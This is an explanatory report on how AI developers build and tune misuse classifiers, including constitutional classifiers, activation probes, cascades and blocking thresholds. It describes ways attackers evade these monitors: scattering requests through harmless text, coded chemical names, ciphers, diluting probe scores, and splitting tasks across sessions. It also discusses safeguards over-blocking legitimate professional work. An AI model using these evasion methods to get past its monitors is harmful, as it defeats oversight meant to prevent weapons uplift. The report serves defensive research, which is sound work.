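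A rule based on topic alone would block both requests, because the student's is about virology and the maintainer's is about a software vulnerability. Fable 5's launch gate for biology worked roughly this way. Such a rule is simple to write, and attackers can't get around it by lying about their purpose, because the lie doesn't change the subject of the question. But it blocks the largest number of harmless requests, and those come from the professions where people ask about the subject most.

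A classifier can end up blocking by topic even when its developers wanted a subtler rule, because harmless conversations between experts use many of the same terms as harmful ones. Earlier detectors often reacted to a few alarming words, He and colleagues found, even though their training had included many harmless examples from the same field. The method that He and colleagues developed reduced the problem but still struggled with long professional conversations full of technical vocabulary.

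A rule based on actionability would allow the student's question. A good answer explains that viruses make errors when they copy themselves, and that changes which help a virus spread tend to become more common. Nobody could carry out an attack with that information. The rule would restrict a detailed laboratory procedure for altering a particular virus, even though the topic is the same.

The maintainer's request is more difficult because the maintainer needs an answer they can act on, and the best confirmation is a file that makes the library crash. A developer that restricts only exploits, which give an attacker control, would let the model produce this file. If the developer restricts every working demonstration, the model can only read the code and give an opinion, and a maintainer who already receives false bug reports written by AI has good reason to want proof. OpenAI's published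 line is ambiguous here because people use "proof of concept" both for a file that causes a crash and for a simple exploit.

The main advantage of an actionability rule is that actionability closely tracks uplift. A vague answer adds little to what anyone can find in a textbook, while a precise one can replace an expert. But professionals also want precision. The vaccine manufacturer with a dying culture needs exact conditions, so a strict rule would still block the manufacturer, though it would serve students and journalists well. The rule also works best when applied to the model's answer. If a classifier reads only the user's question, as Astroware's does, its decision has to be based on a prediction of how detailed the answer will be.

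A rule based on apparent intent would allow honest users the most help. If the student mentions a biology class, the question is plainly educational. Many people give no reason for asking, though, so the rule needs a default for short questions with no context. The sensible default for the student's question is to answer it. The vaccine manufacturer would also get help if the classifier accepted the explanation.

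The maintainer's intent is almost impossible to judge from the text, because an attacker can send an identical request and also claim to maintain the project. Intent rules catch the some people who reveal a harmful purpose, but they are weakest against the capable attackers who worry developers most. Astroware's paired examples have the same limit. They train a classifier to separate a harmful request from a similar harmless one when the wording shows the purpose, and a careful attacker would send the harmless version. Reliable evidence of a user's identity has to come from outside the conversation, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI both run verification programmes.

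### What a written rule looks like

Most rulebooks combine the three tests. He and colleagues published the instructions for a classifier they used for comparison in their research. These are not the rules of a commercial product, but they are short enough to show how the parts fit together. The classifier reads a conversation and answers only YES or NO to whether it involves biological weapons.

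The classifier should answer YES if the conversation links biological agents to deliberate harm, which is mostly a test of intent, or gives "actionable guidance" on tasks such as acquiring, modifying or scaling up a weapon. A further clause covers disguised cases, where "hypothetical, academic, or comparative framing still enables real-world biological harm". The answer is NO if no biology is involved, which is a test of topic. It is also NO if the biology is "clearly for permitted purposes", such as medicine, education, history and defence, and the conversation contains no guidance for an attack.

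The student's question clearly gets a NO, but other harmless cases are less certain. A historian's question about the Soviet weapons programme involves biological agents and deliberate harm, which calls for a YES, but history is a permitted purpose, which calls for a NO. The instructions don't specify which rule takes priority. A novelist whose villain releases a disease is more likely to get a YES, because fiction is not a permitted purpose. The vaccine manufacturer's request for help with scaling up production gets a YES only if the classifier counts that help as guidance for an attack, a phrase the instructions don't define.

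A companion set of instructions for chemistry settles part of this by exempting purposes that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, such as industry, medicine and research. Rule writers can therefore use a definition that governments have already negotiated, although the convention, like the treaty on biological weapons, doesn't cover questions put to software.

Rule writers can resolve many of these conflicts by adding examples of difficult cases and specifying which clause takes precedence. Longer rules cannot solve a problem OpenAI describes in its account of cyber threats, in which a user combines permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful. Someone could ask one model to explain a piece of code, another to find a flaw in it and a third to describe what the resulting crash does to memory. A maintainer might ask all of these questions in a normal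 week. To stop the sequence early, rule writers have to restrict requests that are harmless on their own. Otherwise, stopping the attacker depends on somebody connecting the requests, and no single company can see them all when the attacker uses models from several companies.

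## Training and arranging the classifiers

The simplest way to apply a developer's written rules is to give them to a general-purpose language model and ask whether each conversation breaks them. Anthropic's researchers tried this first, but they got better results from a smaller model trained on many examples based on the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described this method about four months before Anthropic put real-time classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

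### Generating the examples

People seldom ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, so real conversations would provide few training examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples instead. They used a helpful-only model because an ordinary model would refuse much of the work.

Training started from two constitutions, one describing harmful content and the other harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful constitution covers acquiring, producing and delivering chemicals listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on dangerous chemicals. The harmless constitution lists dozens of permitted subjects, including the chemistry of baking and laboratory procedures taught in high school.

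The harmless constitution also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as creating ransomware and building a gun at home, because the researchers wanted this classifier to react only to chemical weapons and left other crimes to other safeguards. A developer that also wants to block exploit writing has to write rules for it and train on them.

The model then wrote questions for the categories in the constitutions, and both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, so another language model removed the refusals. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to treat refusals as harmful.

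To prepare the classifiers for disguised requests and languages other than English, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the instructions that precede a conversation, and rewrote some examples in the style of known jailbreaks. They often combined several of these changes. They also gave the model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new attacks, some of which unfold over a long conversation. Training on attacks that don't work can make the classifier worse, so the researchers recommend checking that each one gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

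To reduce false positives, they added a pool of harmless conversations, which they collected from contractors rather than from customers.

The main advantage of this process is speed. When testers find a weakness, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect and label conversations. The main risk is that artificial conversations may not resemble real ones closely enough. For example, a model may write tidy questions where a chemist would type half a sentence full of abbreviations.

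### An input classifier and an output classifier

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier receives the user's text in a template that describes the task, and predicts a verdict as if it were the next word.

The output classifier receives only the model's answer, so it can't detect harmful content written in a private code. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, as well as openly harmful requests.

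The output classifier also has to work while the answer is still appearing, because language models write one token at a time and users expect to see the text immediately. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

Training the classifier is awkward because it scores every token, but each example has a single label for the whole answer. The researchers trained it to predict that label at every token. The prediction could be either the current token's score or the highest score so far. The highest score matches real use better because the service can't take back a decision to stop an answer. But using the highest score can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer affects what the classifier learns. The researchers began with the current score and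 gradually shifted to the highest score over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier can correctly flag an answer but do so too late. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, a language model judged that the text before the cut was already harmful.

### The automated evaluation

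For the main automated test, the researchers fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research, reports three results:

- The success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%.
- Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations.
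- Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The rise in refusals was about 19 conversations in the sample and was not statistically significant. For comparison, the researchers prompted the larger Sonnet model to act as the classifier, in one version with 32 worked examples. The small fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer additional refusals and cost less.

These classifiers learned from the chemical-weapons constitution, and the attacks all targeted chemical-weapons questions. The 4.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a biology classifier works, and it is even less informative about exploit classifiers. The method could work equally well for biology, but dual-use research makes the rules harder to write. For chemical weapons, the researchers could rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of named chemicals.

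The 10,000 attacks were also limited in variety, because all were disguised versions of ten questions. To test whether the classifiers could handle unfamiliar disguises, the researchers set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. But a program had generated the attempts in advance, so they were not revised in response to the classifiers, as a person's attempts would be.

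A language model graded the answers against lists of what an unguarded model typically reveals. An attack counted as successful if its answer covered at least a quarter of the topics on the list, including at least two harmful ones. This bar is fairly low, so the 4.4% success rate is more reassuring. The researchers warn that such grading sometimes fails to distinguish general knowledge from instructions someone could use.

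The figure for refusals is an average over all kinds of conversation, most of them unrelated to chemistry. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The cost estimate uses Anthropic's prices for each model and the average length of customer conversations, and assumes that the service reuses earlier computation.

Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise in that data generally improved detection. But larger classifiers cost more to run, and a company that serves millions of people has to run them on harmless conversations too. Anthropic therefore focused next largely on making the classifiers cheaper.

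### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) described two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, where the input classifier might miss it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. The output classifier could not decode such an answer because it did not receive the question.

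These disguises often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but two of the disguises lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker would get less reliable help, but the researchers feared that someone would find a disguise that harmed the answers less.

The researchers replaced both classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the question first and then checks the answer alongside it, in small batches as the model writes. This makes substitute names much easier to spot. It also helps with scattered requests, because the model usually has to reassemble them in its answer. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this job without special training.

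With the exchange classifier, human testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers. But it cost about 50% more to run, because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller one that had read the answers.

### Screening cheaply, then looking closely

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier.

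Their screening classifier cost about a third as much to run as the main one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. They set it to catch the vast majority of attacks that testers had already collected, and it then passed about 10% of traffic to the main classifier. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The newer main classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

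In a cascade, the main classifier cannot catch a harmful exchange that the screening classifier misses. A classifier's recall is the share of harmful exchanges it catches. If the screening classifier had a recall of 95% and the main one caught 90% of the harmful exchanges it received, the whole system would catch only 85.5%. The screening classifier therefore needs very high recall, even if this means passing on a lot of harmless text.

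The screening classifier also accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, because it processed every conversation while the main classifier processed only a tenth of them. To reduce compute much further, the researchers needed a way to screen conversations without running a second language model on all of them.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

While a language model works, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. These numbers encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses them as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

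z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant and *z* is the score for that token. A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses activations the main model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

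Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy, which depends on p, the probability the probe assigns to a conversation being harmful. If the conversation is harmful, the penalty is −log(p), which is close to zero when p is high and grows quickly as p falls toward zero. If it is harmless, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which is largest when p is close to 1.

As with the output classifier, the label applies to the whole conversation, but the probe must give a score at every token. If a harmful conversation started with harmless small talk and every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for correctly giving the small talk a low score. Over many conversations, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings moderately high scores.

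Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with softmax weighting, which weights each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. In a simplified conversation with scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last token gets 99.5% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the total penalty is only about 0.06, compared with about 2.05 under equal weights, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still flag the harm when it appears. If the conversation is harmless, the penalty is about 3, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This matches the effect on users, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

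### Why one word should not decide

The drawback of weighting the highest scores so heavily is that a single word, such as the name of a pathogen, may trigger an alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens before they calculate the penalty. Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 around it score −2. By itself, that token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average score is −1.25, which gives about 22%. Real harmful instructions would usually keep the scores high for much longer than one token.

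When the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the 16-token average. It serves the same purpose but requires storing only one number between tokens. In the researchers' tests, averaging and softmax weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

He and colleagues argue that the outcome still depends on too little text, because softmax weighting concentrates on the few most suspicious windows. They changed the training so that the probe averages the eight highest window scores with equal weight. All eight windows have to look suspicious to produce a confident alarm. The windows can overlap, so a single suspicious passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight. The method therefore requires a sustained passage, but not evidence from different parts of the conversation.

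They also added a penalty for uneven scores within the suspicious parts of a text, to discourage isolated peaks. They applied it only to harmless examples, because applying it to harmful conversations tended to weaken detection. A harmful conversation can have legitimate gaps, for instance when someone asks a dangerous question, changes the subject and then returns to it.

With each probe set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful ones than strong earlier probes. If an earlier probe caught 50 in 100, the new one would catch about 68. Another common measure is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one. The new probe raised this from 97.4% to about 98.2%, removing 31.2% of the remaining error. This improvement looks much smaller because the measure includes thresholds at which a product would block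 far too many harmless requests.

Averaging the eight windows seems to provide most of the benefit. In tests on chemical weapons with three open models, it added about one to two points to a score that emphasises low false-positive rates. The penalty for uneven scores added less than one point, and repeated training runs often varied by more than that.

He and colleagues also compared their probe with a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. On Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the two performed about equally well on biology. The probe was clearly better on chemical weapons and clearly worse on general high-stakes conversations. The probe had about 262,000 trained parameters, while the classifier added about 90 million.

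The choice of activations made a surprisingly large difference. Earlier probes usually read the running total that a model passes from one layer to the next. Probes that read the output of particular components inside each layer did better, by as much as 12 points on chemical weapons. A developer can therefore improve a probe considerably with almost no extra computation at run time.

A probe may also detect harm in text that another classifier can't decode. The researchers fine-tuned a model to understand five simple ciphers, then applied to it a probe they had trained on the original model. The probe detected harmful content almost as well in cipher as in plain text. Before the fine-tuning, it had performed little better than chance on the ciphers because the model could not understand them.

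This is encouraging, but the attackers in the study did not try to defeat the probe. He and colleagues point out that someone who knows how it works could surround a harmful request with harmless text to lower the average. They also tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the gain may be larger or smaller on a frontier model.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new main model, whereas a classifier that reads text can move to the next model unchanged.

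### Anthropic's combined system

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get forbidden help. It did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and better than the small screening classifier. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a serious fault in a system that virologists and chemists have to use.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The two tended to make different mistakes, so one often caught what the other missed. Two text classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less. The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores using the same exchanges on which they reported the result, which slightly overstates how well the combination works. This probably matters little, because averaging the scores worked nearly as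 well.

The final system screens every exchange with the probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also examines the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it checked real traffic and recorded its decisions without blocking anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

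| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and one-eighth of that of the cascade without a probe. If the older pair added about as much compute to running the main model as the 2025 classifiers did, the final system adds less than 1%. Anthropic gave up a little precision for this saving, as the final system refuses slightly more often than the two systems before it.

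Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. This makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the 2025 classifiers followed different rules and guarded a different model. The 0.073% in the first row of the table is a fairer starting point. The 0.05% includes correct blocks, so the rate of mistaken blocks is at most 0.05% and probably lower.

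The company also had people attack the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The rules behind this system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so its results are more relevant to biology than those from 2025, but they don't cover cybersecurity. The rules were also limited to a narrow set of weapons content, so the 0.05% figure doesn't show how often Fable 5's much broader classifiers gave users a weaker answer.

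### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens by topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. Related content goes to a second monitor, a reasoning model that uses more compute and judges whether the content breaks the rules.

Topic is too imprecise a test for deciding what to block, but it makes more sense for screening, because biology is easier to recognise than a weapon. However, screening by topic sends a lot of harmless biology to the more compute-intensive monitor. Anthropic's screening stage checks for harmful content directly, so it can send less to that monitor, but harmful content is harder to identify than a topic.

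OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says they focus on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI later said one of their purposes is to detect cyber abuse. It put them on Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Terra, a cheaper one, but not on Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology, but says it adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

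The security company NeuralTrust reports that an alarm from these classifiers pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. If so, OpenAI can make the activation classifiers very sensitive, because most false alarms would only delay the answer briefly. NeuralTrust also says that the topic filter now covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and that it screens every conversation.

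OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The new safeguards may be catching many attacks that the old ones missed, but the increase may also come partly from blocking more harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can obstruct ordinary users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It would be more useful to know what share of attacks the safeguards block and what share of harmless security work they block.

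For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. These percentages reflect the models' training and don't measure how well the classifiers work. OpenAI also gave its monitors more context for checking users it considers high risk, which may help them connect requests that look harmless individually.

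OpenAI's September account of Astra's safeguards leaves out how the activation classifiers work, where their thresholds are set and how often they are wrong. The classifiers might be linear probes like Anthropic's or something more complex. Companies have a good reason to withhold some of this, because an attacker who knew the exact threshold could adjust a request until it passed. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for security reasons. But a company could publish error rates on a well-described set of conversations without revealing how to get past the classifier, as Anthropic partly did.

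### An open classifier

Outsiders can examine *HaloGuard 1.0* much more closely, because Astroware released the weights. Astroware says HaloGuard is the first open-weight classifier to follow the constitutional method. Its two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, are built on the open Qwen3.5 models. Because it checks only prompts, it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

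The data for HaloGuard contains about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. Astroware deliberately included both harmful and harmless prompts in each language. If a language appears mainly in disguised attacks, a classifier may learn to treat the language itself as suspicious and block ordinary people who speak it. Developers who translate harmful examples for variety have to guard against this.

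Across seven public tests of prompt safety, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts, while the larger version flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. Astroware reports that the smaller version scored better than open classifiers more than 30 times its size on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms.

These false-positive rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's much lower 0.05%, because safety tests contain many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while most of what people ask Claude is clearly harmless. The seven tests also cover harm in general, including toxic language, so the scores don't show whether HaloGuard could recognise serious help with a pathogen or a zero-day exploit.

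Astroware says most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful in the tests. That would make the true miss rate lower, but the company was judging its own product. Because the weights are public, other researchers can check this claim by running the same prompts. Attackers can also run HaloGuard on their own computers and try as many disguised prompts as they like without anyone noticing. Attackers who want to practise against Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers have to use accounts that those companies can monitor and close.

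## Setting the threshold and the response to a flag

A classifier scores each exchange, and its developer has to choose the score at which the service steps in. The developer can set this threshold with a simple rule from decision theory, provided someone can quantify the harm from a false positive and from a miss.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. C is the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H is the harm that answering a harmful one would add, beyond what the person could have done anyway. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

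p > C / (C + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken block does 1 unit of harm and answering a seriously harmful request does 100,000. The threshold for blocking is then a 1 in 100,001 chance, or about 0.001%, that the request is seriously harmful. The developer should therefore block a type of request even if only one in 50,000 such requests is harmful, so broad blocking can be rational even when almost everyone blocked is innocent.

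The threshold depends heavily on H, which nobody has measured. It rises to about 1 in 1,000 if H is 1,000 and falls to about 1 in 10 million if H is 10 million. To estimate H, a developer has to guess how likely the person asking is to go through with an attack, how many people it would hurt and how much the answer would contribute. A weapons project may need dozens of answers, so each one accounts for only part of the harm.

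Averaging over the possible values doesn't settle the matter, because the worst case dominates the average. A developer might think H is probably 1,000 but see a 10% chance that it is 1 million. The average is then 100,900, nearly all of it from the pessimistic case. A critic who gives that case a 1% chance gets an average of 10,990 and a threshold about nine times as high. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that past data can't easily show which of them is right.

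C also varies between requests. It might be only 1 unit for a blocked trivia question but 1,000 units for a block that delays work on a treatment. With H at 100,000, the threshold for the treatment request would be about 1%, a thousand times higher than for the trivia question. A developer that uses one average value of C for everyone will block too much professional work.

A classifier's score also differs from p, because training data contains a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. If half the training examples were harmful, a well-calibrated score of 99% means that this score is 99 times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. If only one real request in a million is harmful, a request with that score has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

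In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose an acceptable refusal rate of 0.1% and adjusted each classifier to match it on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Using the same rate makes the comparison between classifiers fair and avoids any explicit estimate of H. But a developer that stops at 0.1% when it could go to 1% is still judging that the next most suspicious requests aren't worth blocking. The refusal rate also depends on the users. Two systems set to 0.1% on WildChat refused less than that on Anthropic's own traffic.

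### Why nearly all flags are mistaken

Seriously harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. If 10 out of 10 million requests are seriously harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.38% of harmless ones will catch 9.5 harmful requests on average and flag about 38,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 4,000 would be correct.

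These inputs are illustrative. The figure of 10 harmful requests is invented. The other two figures resemble Anthropic's results for its first constitutional classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% as a rise in refusals per conversation, not per request.

Whether 38,000 mistaken blocks are acceptable depends on H. At 1 unit each, they do 38,000 units of harm. If H is 100,000, the 9.5 catches prevent 950,000 units, far more than the mistaken blocks cause. If H is below 4,000, the classifier does more harm than good. Even when a classifier is worthwhile overall, its lowest-scoring flags may cause more harm than they prevent, and in that case the developer should raise the threshold.

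Adding a second stage can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose a sensitive first stage flags 98% of harmful requests and 5.5% of harmless ones. A more careful second stage checks only the flagged requests, and flags 95% of the harmful ones it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative too, except the 5.5%, which is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's first stage passed on.

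| Per 10 million requests | Single classifier | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 38,000 | 550,000 | 5,500 |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Flags for each correct one | 4,000 | 56,000 | 590 |

The service blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so their rates multiply. In this example, the two-stage system mistakenly blocks about one-seventh as many requests as the single classifier, but misses slightly more harmful ones. The developer can catch more of these by making the second stage more sensitive, at the expense of some additional mistaken blocks. If that stage flagged 99% of the harmful requests it received and 3% of the harmless ones, the system would catch 9.7 harmful requests and block about 16,500 harmless ones, which is better than the single classifier on both counts.

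In the blocking rule, C is tiny for a first-stage flag, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares to passing a request up to a manager. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the system refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the first stage had passed on.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 exchanges is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A coding agent might go through 500 exchanges on a large task, which raises the chance to about 39%.

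False flags cluster in certain professions, but this arithmetic assumes that every exchange has the same independent risk of one. Rates per session also aren't comparable with rates per request. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions could be true of a classifier that flags one exchange in a thousand, or of one that flags a few users constantly.

### The safety margin

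Anthropic's illustrations of its classifiers place requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. The safety margin is the stretch between the classifier's boundary and the first ambiguous requests. Anthropic says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Requests in the margin are blocked because their p, though low, is still above the threshold.

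The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier rates danger from 0 to 100, harmful requests start at 80, and the service blocks everything above 50. A disguise that lowers the score by 20 points gets a request rated 65 past the classifier, but that request was in the margin and probably harmless. A harmful request rated 85 drops only to 65, so the service still blocks it. If the service blocked only requests above 75, the same disguise would let the harmful request through.

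Anthropic believes the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June was of this minor kind because it got past the classifier without giving an attacker anything new. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The jailbreak had also produced one demonstration of an exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

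If so, answering such requests would add close to zero harm, and the blocking rule gives little support for Anthropic's response, a stricter classifier that flagged more harmless coding work. But the government had taken the report seriously enough to impose export controls, and fixing the bypass probably helped Anthropic get the model back on sale. That is a large benefit to the company and its users, though it is different from preventing an attack.

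A margin gives less protection against a disguise that hides the danger completely. If the classifier can't decode a cipher, for example, a harmful request written in it may score 10 instead of 65, and no practical margin would catch it.

A developer can narrow the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a more accurate classifier, which doesn't necessarily let more through. Anthropic describes its August biology update as mainly the second kind of change. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they block about 60% less in cybersecurity and 40% less in biology.

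### Refusing or falling back

If a flag leads to an outright refusal, a harmless user gets no answer, so C is the answer's whole value. Falling back to a weaker model reduces C to the difference in value between the two models' answers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

If fallback reduces C to a tenth of a unit and H stays at 100,000, the threshold falls from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. The developer can then justify flagging requests that are ten times less likely to be harmful.

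But fallback also reduces the harm a flag prevents, because an attacker gets the weaker model's answer too. If that answer is half as useful to the attacker, a correct flag prevents only half the harm, and the threshold is about 1 in 500,000. If fallback reduced C and H in the same proportion, it would not justify a wider margin.

Fallback therefore works best where the weaker model is almost as good for harmless users but much worse for attackers. Understanding AI found that, just after launch, the question "What is protein?" could trigger a downgrade, but C is low there because Opus can answer it well. In exploit development, H stays high because Opus is far weaker than Fable and has safeguards of its own. Drug design is a harder case because the researcher loses the same advanced ability that Anthropic wants to keep from an attacker, so C and H are both high.

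OpenAI also uses fallback, and its *Cyber Safety* warned developers that the company's systems might flag legitimate security work as misuse and reroute it to GPT-5.2. With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may also tell users that a request needs more safety checks, which can delay the answer. A short delay inconveniences a harmless user even less than a fallback does, provided the check then lets the answer through.

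Developers sometimes block a flagged request outright instead of offering a weaker model. Opus 5 has a classifier for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the service blocks these attempts. Anthropic doesn't give a reason there, but the weaker model's reasoning might also be useful to someone collecting it.

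### Stopping, reviewing and suspending

When a classifier stops an answer halfway through, one false alarm can ruin a long piece of work. Users, including attackers, keep the text already on the screen, so stopping an answer late prevents less harm than blocking the question. However, a classifier that acts later uses more evidence.

Human review after the conversation doesn't interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built at Anthropic for choosing which conversations people should review. After each answer, the service asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, then gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed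 the conversation.

On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier can be wrong, these percentages measure agreement with it, not the share of all misuse the method finds. Anthropic says that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

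A 1% error rate would be far too high for blocking. In 10 million conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false flags, 20 times as many as a rate of 0.05%. But BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment flags conversations for investigation without blocking them. The priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases. Harmless users mainly lose privacy, because Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation.

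Suspension hurts a harmless user more than any other response to a flag, because it cuts off all their work rather than one answer. It can also prevent the most harm by stopping an attacker's later requests. If only one flag in 4,000 is correct, suspending everyone after a single flag would be indefensible, so developers look for a pattern. OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic exceeds set thresholds.

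Developers can also use a person's history in milder ways. Anthropic may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, then remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. For the Opus 5 models, the company is also working to factor in "account trust signals". Both measures fit the blocking rule, because evidence about the user changes p even when the request stays the same.

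Repeated flags on one user are weaker evidence than they appear. If a classifier mistakes 10% of a penetration tester's requests for attacks, the tester gets about 20 false flags in 200 requests. These all come from the classifier misunderstanding the tester's job, so they shouldn't count as 20 independent signs of bad intent.

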